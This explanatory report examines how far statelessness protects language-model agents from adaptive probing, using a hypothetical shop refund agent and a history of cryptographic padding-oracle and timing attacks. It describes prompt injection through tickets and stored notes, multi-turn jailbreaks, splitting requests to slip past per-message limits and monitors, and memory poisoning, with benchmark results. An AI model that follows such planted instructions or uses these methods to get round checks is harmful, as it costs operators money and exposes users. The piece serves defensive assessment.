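# How much statelessness protects language model agents from adaptive probing attacks

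## What a stateless agent is and how adaptive probing works

In an adaptive probing attack, someone sends a system many inputs and uses each reply to choose the next input. Cryptographers have long worried about such attacks on "oracles", which are systems that answer whatever anyone sends them and reveal something about a secret by answering. Adaptive probing is now a concern for language model agents too. In these programs, a large language model (a neural network that continues text) decides what to do, and ordinary software carries out the decision. Many agents are stateless, meaning they start each request with no record of earlier ones, but an attacker can remember all the earlier requests and replies.

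### Where an agent's memory sits

An agent consists of a model and the code around it, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness writes the model's input, reads its output, runs tools such as a database search or a payment, and feeds the results back in for the next step. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent in nearly the same way, as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools.

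On its own, the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Van Duijn and colleagues write it as a function, f(p) → a, that takes a prompt p and returns an answer a. Training sets the parameters, the numbers inside the network. Answering a prompt does not change them, and the model has nowhere else to store the exchange. A second call can therefore take account of the first only if its prompt includes the text of the first.

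Chatbots can follow a conversation because the software around them includes the conversation so far in every new prompt. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless and tells developers to send the full history each time. It adds that earlier turns attributed to the model need not have come from it. The model receives the history as input and has no copy of its own to compare it with.

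Companies also sell memory as a convenience. OpenAI describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", but it offers developers a conversation object that lasts across sessions and devices, or a pointer from each request to the previous response. Even with the pointer, OpenAI bills all the earlier text in the chain as input again, because the model rereads the whole exchange at every turn. Anthropic has a shorter-lived version in beta, a message thread that expires five minutes after its last request. For memory that lasts weeks or months, developers build a separate store. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) surveys these designs and describes them as a loop in which the agent writes notes, manages them and later reads them back into the prompt. Someone has to add each of these kinds of memory deliberately, and an agent without any of them is stateless.

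### An agent that can pay refunds

When a customer sends a ticket to a hypothetical online shop's support agent, the harness builds a prompt from the shop's refund policy, the ticket and the order details, and the model decides what to do. The harness sends the reply and pays any refund of up to $50 that the model approved, without asking a human. It then discards the prompt. The next ticket starts from the policy again, even if the same customer sends it five minutes later.

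The attacker is a customer to whom the shop owes nothing and who wants a refund anyway.

Researchers already test similar set-ups. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support desk where the agent may offer a small goodwill credit but needs the finance department's approval for anything larger. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tests customer-service agents against simulated customers who want a refund in a form the shop has not authorised.

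The invented agent is more stateless than most real ones because it sees what the customer bought and whether the order arrived, but nothing about earlier tickets or refunds. A real shop's order records would usually show earlier refunds, and an agent that looked them up would have a kind of memory. If a customer writes that a colleague promised the money yesterday, the invented agent cannot check that claim.

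### Stateless and stateful defenders

Call whatever decides on a query the defender. It might be the model itself, or a separate classifier that screens what goes in and out. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, give a definition for classifiers that carries over to the refund agent without change. Let x_1, x_2, x_3 and so on be the queries in the order in which they arrive, and let the defender answer each with 1 for "reject" or 0 for "allow". A stateless defender computes

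C(x_t) ∈ {0, 1},

so its decision on query x_t depends on that query alone. A stateful defender keeps a record S of what it has seen. It decides from the query together with the record as it stood beforehand, and then updates the record by some rule U:

C_s(x_t, S_(t-1)) ∈ {0, 1}, and S_t = U(S_(t-1), x_t),

with S_0 empty. For the shop, x_t is the t-th ticket together with its order details. A very crude stateful version might let S be a count of refund requests from each payment card, let U add one to the count whenever a ticket comes in, and have C_s reject everything from a card after its third request. The fourth ticket would then fail even if it repeated the first word for word. Under C that cannot happen, except by chance.

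A stateless agent may give different answers to two identical tickets, because models usually pick their words partly at random. The agent is still stateless because the second answer does not depend on the first, and the probability of a refund for a given ticket stays the same as long as nobody changes the model or the policy.

A defender can store past interactions and still be stateless. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, and a shop might keep its tickets for years, but the defender is still computing C(x_t) as long as that record does not enter the next decision. Conversation memory does make later decisions depend on earlier messages, but usually only within one conversation, so an attacker who opens a new conversation is back at the empty record S_0.

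Sabolić and colleagues describe the safety classifiers that AI developers have deployed as primarily stateless. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) note in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that standard monitors score one agent's context at a time, while a stateful monitor can pool evidence from many accounts.

### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

The two main kinds of attack on language models are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material an agent reads, to make the agent act for the attacker. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning traces many such weaknesses to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. For example, the shop's policy and the customer's ticket reach the model as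 one stretch of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", something that holds authority on another's behalf and that an outsider can talk into misusing it. The refund agent's authority is worth $50 a ticket. An attacker may also get the money just by lying about a parcel. The shop loses the same amount either way, so any undeserved refund counts as a successful attack.

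Suppose the attacker writes a hundred tickets in advance and sends them in order, whatever comes back. That is a fixed list, and it is roughly how a static security test works. An adaptive attacker chooses each query in the light of earlier replies. If y_t is the reply to x_t, the attacker follows some rule A:

x_t = A(x_1, y_1, …, x_(t-1), y_(t-1)).

The attacker's rule takes the whole history as input, much as C_s does. When an adaptive attacker probes a stateless agent, only the attacker remembers earlier exchanges.

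*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes two conditions. In one, the attacker never sees a response. In the other, the attacker may send several queries, learns after each whether it worked, and rewrites the next. In both, the attacker has access only to text, not to the model's internals. "Adaptive" has a second meaning in machine learning, where it often describes an attacker who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of prompt injection, calls the two kinds "iterative-adaptive" and "defense-adaptive". An attacker can be both, but the agent's lack of memory matters most for iterative attackers, because they learn from replies.

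Two quantities describe how far such an attacker can get. The query budget, q, is the number of queries the attacker can send across all sessions and accounts. The success rate per attempt, p, is the chance that one query achieves the goal. If p is one in a thousand and the attacker can send a thousand tickets, the shop should expect to pay about one undeserved refund even if the attacker learns nothing. Against a stateless agent, p for a given ticket does not depend on how many tickets came before it. An adaptive attacker tries to find tickets with a higher p.

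### Does forgetting help the defender or the attacker?

An agent's lack of memory might hinder an attacker, but it might also help by making the agent a fixed target that never detects the testing. There are reasonable arguments for both.

A stateless agent keeps nothing from a ticket after it closes, so an attacker cannot use a false story from one ticket to support the next, or build a relationship with the agent over a week of friendly messages. Instructions hidden in a ticket do not carry over either. Statelessness also protects other customers' information, since an agent cannot disclose what is no longer in its prompt. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) includes a scenario in which attacking models tried to extract a previous user's secret from a coding assistant's context. In 60 attack runs against each of three models, Claude Opus 4.6 revealed the secret in 30 runs,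 GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3. None of them could have revealed it if it had not been in the prompt. Newer models have since replaced all three, and the rates may well have changed.

A human clerk who had read four versions of the same story would be suspicious of the fifth, but the refund agent reads the fifth as if it were the first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, lists as a drawback of having no memory that an agent cannot learn from experience and so repeats its mistakes. An attacker who finds one of these mistakes can therefore exploit it again. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) formally models an adaptive attack as a learning process in which the defender chooses a design once and then faces an opponent who keeps updating.

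Jain and colleagues built their benchmark around this imbalance. An attacking language model gets up to 15 attempts at a task. It keeps its earlier inputs, the replies, and a note of whether each attempt succeeded, while the defending model starts a fresh session every time. Across 945 contests, the first attempt succeeded 0 to 1% of the time, depending on the defending model. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 7.9% of the time against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. That rise does not prove that the attackers learned anything, because 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success about 14% of the time.

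In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues tested the effect of learning directly. They ran the attacker on three of the tasks with and without access to its own history, allowing up to 15 attempts either way. It won 13 of 36 contests with the history and none of 36 without it. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the attacker had submitted repaired code, which the defender was arguably right to approve, but 11 to none is still a wide gap for such a small sample. At least on these tasks, remembering earlier attempts mattered far more than the number of attempts.

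They also tested whether a successful attack would work again. They replayed the input sequences from 62 successful contests, unchanged, against fresh sessions of the same model, and the replays succeeded in 125 of 186 trials (67%). Each replay included the failed attempts as well, so a single winning input would probably succeed somewhat less often. This is still a problem for the shop, because a customer who has found a ticket that works can send it again, and the agent has no way to recognise it.

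In a further comparison, Jain and colleagues let the defending model keep the dialogue from earlier attempts. With the attacker's instructions unchanged, the attacker's success fell by roughly half, from 31 of 54 contests to 17. When they rewrote those instructions to suit a continuing dialogue, the attacker succeeded in only 8 of 54. However, the experiment kept the attacker inside a session that the defender could remember. The refund agent's customer can open a new ticket, perhaps from a new account, and the shop's memory then helps little unless its software can link the two tickets.

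## List what the agent, its operator and the attacker each remember

The refund agent keeps no record of a ticket after handling it, but the shop that runs it does, and the company that supplies the model may too. An assessment of a stateless agent therefore starts with a list of the places where a record of a request could survive. For each place, the assessor needs to know what it holds and for how long, who can add text to it, and whether the agent reads it before deciding on the next request.

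### Where a request can leave a record

The context window is the text a model can take in during one call. An agent may call its model many times on one task and adds each tool result to the prompt, so even an agent that forgets everything between tasks builds up a record within a task.

The service a developer picks may store the session, which is the conversation that the harness repeats in each new prompt. OpenAI says its chat completions service stores no conversation for later use by default, but its conversations and hosted agents services store theirs until the developer deletes them. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes the company's hosted agents as stateful, with transcripts that normally last until the customer deletes them.

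A long-term store carries material from one session to the next. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides its contents into facts about the user or the environment, records of past actions and their outcomes, and procedures the agent can reuse. According to the paper, an attacker does the most damage by tampering with procedures, because the agent carries them out directly.

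Logs and account records belong to the operator, and a typical agent has two operators. The shop has tickets, orders and payments, and the model's supplier has its own logs, even where its service is stateless. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic does not keep conversation content from its developer interface by default, but it requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2. It says this is because some forms of misuse "only become detectable across many requests". Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers whose prompts it has agreed not to store.

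CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that businesses with strict data rules objected to the 30-day requirement, and that some, including Microsoft, restricted their internal use of the models. Eligible customers can now use these models while keeping the safety data in their own storage. An assessor looking for the log that could expose an attack may therefore find it in the customer's storage.

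Model providers also cache prompts. OpenAI stores the model's intermediate calculations for up to 24 hours so that a later prompt with the same opening is processed faster. The cache adds no text to the later prompt, so it does not make the agent stateful.

The model's weights can act as a very slow memory if the provider trains on users' conversations. OpenAI has not trained on data from its developer interface since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic also requires permission to train on such data. Consumer users of Claude can switch off training on their chats, but Anthropic says the data will remain in models it has already trained. Anything that enters the weights through training reaches every user of the new version, usually long after the original exchange.

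### What forgetting removes

In a multi-turn attack, the attacker builds up a story over several mild messages in a conversation, so that the model has already accepted most of it by the time the real request arrives. If the shop ran its support as a chat, a customer might spend several messages getting the agent to agree that the courier is unreliable before asking for money. With the ticket-based agent, that customer has to make the whole case in one message.

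Two studies from the networking company Cisco suggest this could matter a lot. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models whose weights anyone can download. Multi-turn attacks succeeded between 25.86% and 92.78% of the time, two to ten times the single-turn rates, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) then tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. Against GPT-5.4, 2.74% of the single prompts and 24.68% of the multi-turn attacks succeeded. The rates were 2.19% and 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 18.10% and 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro.

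Three Amazon models failed less often on multi-turn attacks than on single prompts. Nova Micro failed on 64.91% of single prompts but only 30.85% of multi-turn attacks, so an operator using that model would have no reason to expect much benefit from clearing the history. Settings also affected failure rates. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut its multi-turn failure rate from 88.30% to 43.47%.

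Not all of the gap can be attributed to accumulated history, because an attacker in a long conversation also gets more attempts and more replies to learn from. A stateless agent limits neither. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, found that reported success depends substantially on how many turns and retries the attacker may use. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared the two formats on the same harmful aims and still found that conversations succeeded more often, especially longer ones.

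In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) compared attack methods by allowing each one twelve calls to the target model per task. The tasks were fifty harmful multiple-choice questions in biology, and an attack succeeded if it got the correct answer. One method worked through a conversation, and three tried to get the answer in a single message. The best single-message method did better than the conversational one on six of the seven target models, including GPT-5 (18.7% to 13.0%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (46.7% to 20.7%). On o3-mini, the conversational method did better, by 86.1% to 84.7%. These are older models and the test covers only one conversational method, but it is the closest match to the shop's situation, where an attacker who cannot continue a conversation can still send twelve separate tickets. Clearing the history probably protects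 the agent less than Cisco's figures suggest.

Forgetting works much better against memory poisoning, in which text from an untrusted source gets into an agent's long-term store and influences later sessions. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the claim as a user preference could leak every invoice from then on.

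Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens with five memory systems. They gave an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna a series of tasks, each in a fresh context, with only its stored memories carried over. They planted one text in something the agent read during the first task and did not intervene again. Across 93 such series, the text caused the attacker's intended behaviour in at least one later task in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs, depending on the memory system. Optimising the wording raised the range to 30.1% to 71.0%. With one system, checking only the first session would have missed most of the damage, because the optimised text succeeded there only 4.3% of the time but affected later sessions in 30.1% of runs.

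Dash and colleagues attacked two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and reported average success rates of 50.46% for the attacks and 41.05% for later retrieval. Agents that wrote and read their memories more readily were easier to exploit. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) reports that once an assistant had retrieved a false memory during a related task, it took the attacker's intended action in 60 to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model.

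A memory store that already holds plenty of correct material is harder to poison. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), relevant and correct memories reduced the injection success rate on GPT-4o-mini to 25%. When Yang and colleagues first filled the stores with about 50 ordinary conversations, the planted text never affected a later task in one system but still did in 45% of runs in another. An agent with no long-term store avoids this problem because it doesn't carry planted text into the next session.

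### What forgetting leaves in place

The single-turn results above fairly describe what a stateless agent still faces. Each ticket an attacker sends is a one-message attack on a fresh session, and none of the 15 closed models Cisco tested resisted all such attacks. Planted text can also succeed without memory. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the unoptimised text succeeded in 21 to 25% of runs during the same session in which the agent read it.

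An injection can also come back without the agent remembering it. Dash and colleagues point out that an ordinary prompt injection has to be in the context every time, while memory poisoning needs only one successful write. But an agent that fetches the same document for every task puts the injection back in its own context each time. If the shop's order details include a delivery note written by the customer, any instructions in that note would reach the refund agent with every ticket about the order. Clearing the agent's memory would not help, because the note is in the shop's database and the agent reads it again for each ticket. The inventory should therefore include every source that the agent consults repeatedly and that an outsider can edit.

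The attacker also keeps their notes and can share them with others. The shop can make the notes less useful by changing the model or the policy, since a ticket that worked against the old version may fail against the new one.

### What forgetting costs

A stateless agent cannot count an attacker's attempts. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. Any single variation may look like an odd but isolated request, so the strongest evidence of an attack is the number of variations.

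A stateless agent also cannot recognise a harmful request that someone has split into harmless parts. A customer who wants $200 for one order can stay within the refund agent's $50 limit by sending four tickets, each asking for $50 for a different item. The agent handles each ticket without knowing about the other three, so it may approve all four if each is plausible, even though it would have had to refuse the full claim or pass it to a person.

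*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) formally distinguishes direct harm from split requests, or decomposition attacks. Harm is direct if at least one message achieves the harmful aim by itself. In a split request, the messages achieve the aim together, and no single message needs to achieve it alone. An attacker can also send the parts to different tools or agents, so none of them receives the whole.

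Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured how well splitting works against models that refuse the full request. GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of their biology questions when asked directly. When an attacker used a weaker model to break each question into innocent-looking parts and combine the answers, the rate rose to 45.3% with an existing method and 50.6% with an improved one. Comparing these rates with 1.3% exaggerates the gain, because refusals pushed that figure below the score expected from random guessing on multiple-choice questions. But the weaker model could not answer these questions alone, so the extra correct answers came from GPT-5's help. Splitting helped less with models that were already willing to answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 64.7% right when asked directly and about 80% with splitting, and ordinary jailbreaks did better than splitting.

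A filter that reads one message at a time sees little evidence of a harmful request that has been split into parts. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, a mixture of parts from harmful and harmless questions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.60 on the split requests and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89. They also cite a threat report on real-world splitting, in which people used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. These people made separate requests for things like cover letters and interview answers, which many honest applicants also ask for.

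An operator can detect both repetition and splitting by linking the queries in its records, but it may do so too late to prevent losses. If the shop reviews its refunds every Friday, a customer who finds a working ticket on Monday has four days to use it. The shop may then recover some of the money or close the account, but it can't stop the payments it has already made.

### The inventory for the support agent

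The table applies if the shop uses a stateless service from an outside supplier and has not agreed to let anyone train on its tickets.

| Place | What is kept | Attack it enables | Attack it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Policy, ticket and order details, until the reply | One-message attacks; injection through the ticket or order details | An attack that is obvious from one ticket |
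| Session | Nothing between tickets | None; in a chat, multi-turn pressure | None; in a chat, a story that changes |
| Long-term store | Nothing | None; with stored notes, memory poisoning | None; with stored notes, a repeated story |
| Shop's records | Tickets, orders and refunds, perhaps for years | Repeated injection through text the agent fetches again | Repeated claims and split refunds, on review |
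| Supplier's logs | Often up to 30 days of prompts and replies | None against the refund decision | Large-scale misuse of the model |
| Model's weights | Nothing from these tickets | None; with training on tickets, planted examples | None directly |
| Attacker's notes | Every ticket, reply and refund | Reuse and improvement of what worked | None, since the shop cannot read them |

The supplier's logs probably won't help this shop much. The supplier collects them to enforce its own usage policies, and a polite lie about a missing parcel may not break any rule the supplier checks for. All the tickets also arrive through the shop's account, so the supplier may not know which customer wrote which one.

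The shop's refund records are much more useful, but the agent does not read them. The shop could add the dates and amounts of earlier refunds on the same order to the agent's prompt. This would be enough to expose the four $50 claims, and the customer cannot write instructions in a list of dates and amounts. Adding notes on past conversations would create a risk of memory poisoning, because the notes would contain the customer's own words.

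## What padding oracles showed about one-bit replies

The refund agent's attacker can keep every reply, and even a bare refusal may be useful. Error messages in cryptography proved useful to attackers, though many people had once thought them not worth keeping. From 1998 onwards, researchers published a series of attacks on servers that revealed only whether a decrypted message had the required format. Cryptographers call such a server a padding oracle, after the filler bytes, or padding, that bring a message up to a fixed length. These servers needed no record of earlier queries, and each reply revealed at most one bit, a yes or a no, but attackers could use the replies to decrypt whole messages without obtaining the key.

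### A million yes-or-no replies

In RSA encryption, a server publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third number, d, secret. Anyone can encrypt a message m, written as a number smaller than n, by computing c = m^e mod n, the remainder after dividing m^e by n. The server decrypts c by computing m = c^d mod n.

An attacker who does not know m can still multiply it by s, because c × s^e decrypts to m × s mod n. With the toy values n = 55, e = 3 and d = 27, the message 2 encrypts to 8. Multiplying 8 by 3^3 gives 216, which is 51 mod 55, and 51 decrypts to 6, or 2 × 3.

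Software that uses RSA pads the message first. Under the standard PKCS #1 v1.5, the padded block starts with the bytes 00 and 02, followed by at least eight random non-zero bytes, another 00, and then the data. Bleichenbacher's 1998 paper, *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*, showed that an attacker could decrypt messages using only a server's check of this format. One target was SSL 3.0, a predecessor of the TLS protocol that protects web traffic today. An SSL client chose a secret, encrypted it with the server's public key and sent it. If the decrypted block had the wrong format, the server sent an error message and closed the connection.

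Suppose an attacker has recorded somebody else's encrypted secret, c. The attacker picks a number s, sends c × s^e mod n to the server and waits to see whether an error comes back. If the server accepts the format, the attacker knows that m × s mod n starts with 00 02. For a key that is k bytes long, this means

2B ≤ m × s mod n < 3B, where B = 2^(8(k−2)).

Only certain ranges of m satisfy this condition. The attacker uses those ranges to choose the next s and continues until only one value of m is left. The attacker doesn't know the secret needed to complete any of these connections, but the server has already replied by the time each one fails.

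With a 1024-bit key, a random number has the right format only about once in 183,000 tries, so the attacker uses most of the queries to find the first few acceptances. After that, the attacker knows enough about m to pick much better multipliers, and needs only about six queries to halve the remaining range. Bleichenbacher estimated that the whole attack would take about 2^20 (roughly a million) queries. In his tests with 512-bit and 1024-bit keys, it took between 300,000 and 2 million.

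The server in this attack was a stateless defender and closed the connection after every badly formatted message. That did not protect the secret, because the server used the same private key in the next connection and the attacker still had the recorded message.

Cryptographers already called this kind of attack an adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack. The attacker submits encrypted messages for decryption and chooses each one after seeing the earlier results. The usual theory, including the formal game used to define security, assumed that the attacker received complete decrypted messages, whereas Bleichenbacher needed only an error message. He noted that people often dismissed the weakness as theoretical because of that assumption.

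### How much a yes or no is worth

A yes-or-no reply carries a full bit of information only if both answers are equally likely. When the attacker expects a yes once in 183,000 tries, the average reply carries about a ten-thousandth of a bit. An attacker who can ask questions where yes and no are closer to equally likely needs far fewer of them.

The next version of the RSA standard introduced OAEP, a padding scheme with an integrity check that was meant to stop Bleichenbacher's attack. *A Chosen Ciphertext Attack on RSA Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP)* (Manger, 2001) described an attack on OAEP that needed about a thousandth as many queries. Before the integrity check, the server tests whether the decrypted number is small enough to fit into k − 1 bytes. An attacker who can distinguish a failure of this size test from a failure of the integrity check learns whether the multiplied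 message is above or below a known boundary. By choosing multipliers that make both answers about equally likely, the attacker can halve the range of possible messages with most queries. The attack needs a little over log2 n queries, or about 1,100 for a 1024-bit key and 2,200 for a 2048-bit key.

Longer keys are therefore a poor defence. Doubling the key length makes it far harder to derive the private key from the public one, but it only doubles the number of queries Manger's attack needs. Bleichenbacher's attack may need slightly fewer queries against a longer key, because a longer block is more likely to contain the second 00 byte that the format requires. In *Efficient Padding Oracle Attacks on Cryptographic Hardware* (2012), Bardou, Focardi and colleagues estimated 371,843 queries for a 1024-bit key and 335,065 for a 2048-bit key.

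Bardou and colleagues wanted to attack smartcards, USB security tokens and the Estonian electronic identity card, which decrypt too slowly for a million queries to be practical. In their tests, Bleichenbacher's original algorithm took a median of 163,183 queries and a mean of 215,982 over 1,000 runs, each starting from a message with valid padding. They then improved the choice of queries by dividing the hidden message as well as multiplying it, and by skipping multipliers that earlier replies had ruled out. With the same one-bit reply, the median fell to 14,501 and the mean to 49,001.

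The devices did not all check the padding equally strictly, and this made an even larger difference.

| What the device checks | Original attack, median queries | Improved attack, median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first two bytes | 22,641 | 3,768 |
| The full padding format | 163,183 | 14,501 |
| The full format and the exact length of the data | Too slow to measure | 12,525,835 |

A stricter check accepts fewer messages, so the attacker needs more queries to get each yes. The improved attack needed over 3,000 times as many queries against the strictest check as against the loosest, although each reply was still a single yes or no. An estimate of how many queries an attack needs must therefore account for how often the answer is yes, and it can go out of date when someone finds a better way to choose the queries.

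### Confirming one byte at a time

In 2002, Vaudenay, in *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding*, found a cheaper attack on a different kind of encryption, in which both sides share a secret key. A block cipher encrypts a fixed number of bytes at a time, for example eight. Let C stand for the encryption of one block and C⁻¹ for its decryption. To encrypt a longer message, a method called cipher block chaining (CBC) combines each plaintext block x_i with the previous encrypted block y_(i−1):

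y_i = C(x_i ⊕ y_(i−1)), and therefore x_i = C⁻¹(y_i) ⊕ y_(i−1).

The symbol ⊕, called XOR, compares two values bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Applying the same value twice cancels it out, so 3C ⊕ 01 = 3D and 3D ⊕ 01 = 3C. (These are bytes in hexadecimal notation, where two characters stand for a number from 0 to 255.)

If the last block of the message is n bytes short, the sender adds n bytes that each have the value n. The padded message ends in 01, or 02 02, or 03 03 03, and so on. If the message already fills the last block, the sender adds a whole block of padding. The receiver decrypts the message, checks the padding and removes it.

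Suppose the attacker has captured an encrypted block y and the block before it, and can tell whether the server accepts a message's padding. The attacker sends a made-up block r followed by y. The server computes C⁻¹(y) ⊕ r and checks whether the result ends in valid padding. The attacker does not know C⁻¹(y), but can change any byte of the result by changing the same byte of r.

1. The attacker tries different values for the last byte of r until the server accepts the padding. The result then most likely ends in 01. If the accepted value was 3D, the last byte of C⁻¹(y) must be 3D ⊕ 01 = 3C.
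2. The attacker combines this byte with the last byte of the real previous block. If that byte is 59, the plaintext byte is 3C ⊕ 59 = 65, which stands for the letter "e".
3. The attacker changes the last byte of r to 3E, so that the result ends in 02, and tries values for the second-last byte until the server accepts 02 02. This reveals the second-last byte of the plaintext.
4. The attacker continues with 03 03 03 and longer paddings until the whole block is known.

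Occasionally the first accepted result ends in 02 02 or a longer padding sequence instead of 01. The attacker can detect this with a few extra queries.

A byte has 256 possible values, so finding one takes 128 tries on average, and finding an eight-byte block takes 8 × 128 = 1,024. If the server confirmed only complete blocks, the attacker would need about 2^63 tries on average to search the 256^8 = 2^64 possibilities. At a thousand tries a second, that would take nearly 300 million years, while Vaudenay's attack would take about one second.

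The difference arises because the attacker can confirm each byte separately, so the numbers of possibilities for the eight bytes add up (256 + 256 + …) instead of multiplying (256 × 256 × …). If the refund agent's replies showed which parts of a false story were convincing, its attacker could likewise work on one part at a time.

### When the first error ends the session

Vaudenay's attack works best against a server that carries on after an error. WTLS, a version of TLS for early mobile phones, did this and sent its padding errors unencrypted. In ordinary TLS, a padding error ended the session, and the next session used a new key. Vaudenay called a system that ends the session this way a "bomb oracle" because it either answers or explodes, after which the attacker can no longer use it.

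In this case, changing the key after an error protects the message, because the captured block becomes useless for further queries and the attacker cannot build on a wrong guess. The attacker has a 1 in 256 chance of guessing the last byte of a block, but only a 1 in 65,536 chance of guessing the last two, because the possibilities for each byte multiply.

A year later, in *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel*, Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues showed that the protection disappears if the same secret is sent again in the next session. They attacked Outlook Express, an email program that sent the user's password to the mail server at every login. Each session had a new key, so the encrypted block changed, but the password and its position stayed the same. The attacker intercepted the connection and used each session to test one guess about how the password block ended. The session then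 broke, and the attacker waited for the next one.

By default, Outlook Express checked for mail every five minutes and logged in separately for each folder. A user with five folders therefore produced 60 sessions an hour. The program detected the errors but kept logging in.

Canvel and colleagues calculated that the attack would need 166 sessions for an even chance of recovering an eight-character password from a list of 712,786 words. This would take about half an hour if the program checked for mail every minute. The same chance of recovering a block of eight random bytes would take 4,239 sessions. A 99% chance would take 380 sessions for the dictionary word and 11,335 for the random block.

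The attack had practical limits. The attacker had to be on the same local network, and the researchers had to configure the mail server to use only CBC encryption, since Outlook Express would otherwise have chosen a different method. Sometimes the last few characters of the password were in a block that the attack could not reach. The banking systems the researchers knew of were safer, because they did not send a reusable password and blocked access after several failures.

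The refund agent's model and refund policy also stay the same between tickets, so anything an attacker has learned about them still applies.

### Identical errors with different timings

Sending the same error message for every failure is an obvious but fragile repair. Bleichenbacher reported that a colleague checked three SSL servers and found only one that both tested messages fully and did not reveal the type of failure through different alerts. The RSA standard that Manger attacked already required identical error messages, but Manger explained that a programmer might spell one message differently, a log might record the details, or one kind of failure might take longer than another. An attacker could even make the server process so much extra data before one of the failures that the delay could be measured with a wristwatch.

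Canvel and colleagues relied on timing too. TLS encrypted its error messages, and OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, had responded to Vaudenay's attack by sending the same error for bad padding as for a bad message authentication code (MAC). A MAC is a tag that the sender computes with a secret key so that the receiver can detect changes to the message. The server checked the padding first and computed the MAC only if the padding was valid. With very long messages, it took 21.57 milliseconds on average to reject bad padding and 23.63 milliseconds to reject a bad MAC. The researchers found the difference even easier to detect in the repaired version of OpenSSL than in earlier ones.

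A single measurement is unreliable because response times vary, so the attacker repeats it. In the formula that Canvel and colleagues used, the number of measurements per guess is proportional to σ²/Δ², where Δ is the difference between the two average times and σ is the spread of the measurements. If the defender halves the difference, the attacker needs four times as many measurements. Adding random delays increases σ, which also increases the number of measurements needed, but an attacker who can send enough queries can average the delays out.

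Later versions of TLS had servers compute the MAC even when the padding was wrong. The TLS 1.2 standard acknowledged that a "small timing channel" remained, but its designers did not believe anyone could exploit it. In 2013, Nadhem AlFardan and Kenny Paterson exploited it with an attack called Lucky Thirteen. OpenSSL's fix introduced another padding oracle, which researchers disclosed in 2016.

Timing differences also made Bleichenbacher's attack work again. In *Everlasting ROBOT*, Kario (2023) tested several cryptographic libraries and named the resulting attack Marvin. In the Python library M2Crypto, the time for a 155-microsecond operation differed by about 0.6 microseconds between valid and invalid padding. Kario used this difference to decrypt a message on an ordinary laptop in about nine hours, with Bleichenbacher's original algorithm and 163,000 calls. In another Python library, cryptography,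 the difference was 7.5 microseconds and the attack took just under four hours.

Those tests called the library on the attacker's own machine, which is much easier than attacking a distant server. For an attacker connected to the same network switch as the victim, Red Hat's *The Marvin Attack* estimates that an attack would take a few days against a vulnerable version of OpenSSL and a couple of hours against NSS, the library in the Firefox browser. Red Hat also reports detecting differences of a few processor cycles across several kilometres of a working network. According to Red Hat, the size of the timing difference affects only how many observations an attacker needs.

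The leaks often came from code outside the padding check. In GnuTLS, the likely cause was a debug logging function. In OpenSSL and NSS, general-purpose arithmetic code dropped leading zeros from large numbers, so smaller numbers took slightly less time to process. The arithmetic was correct, and a programmer who reviewed only the error messages would not have found the leak.

### Repairs that remove the difference

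A server can continue as if the message were valid instead of reporting an error. A TLS server that finds an RSA-encrypted secret in the wrong format is supposed to substitute a random secret and continue. The connection then fails whether or not the padding was valid, because the attacker does not know the secret in either case.

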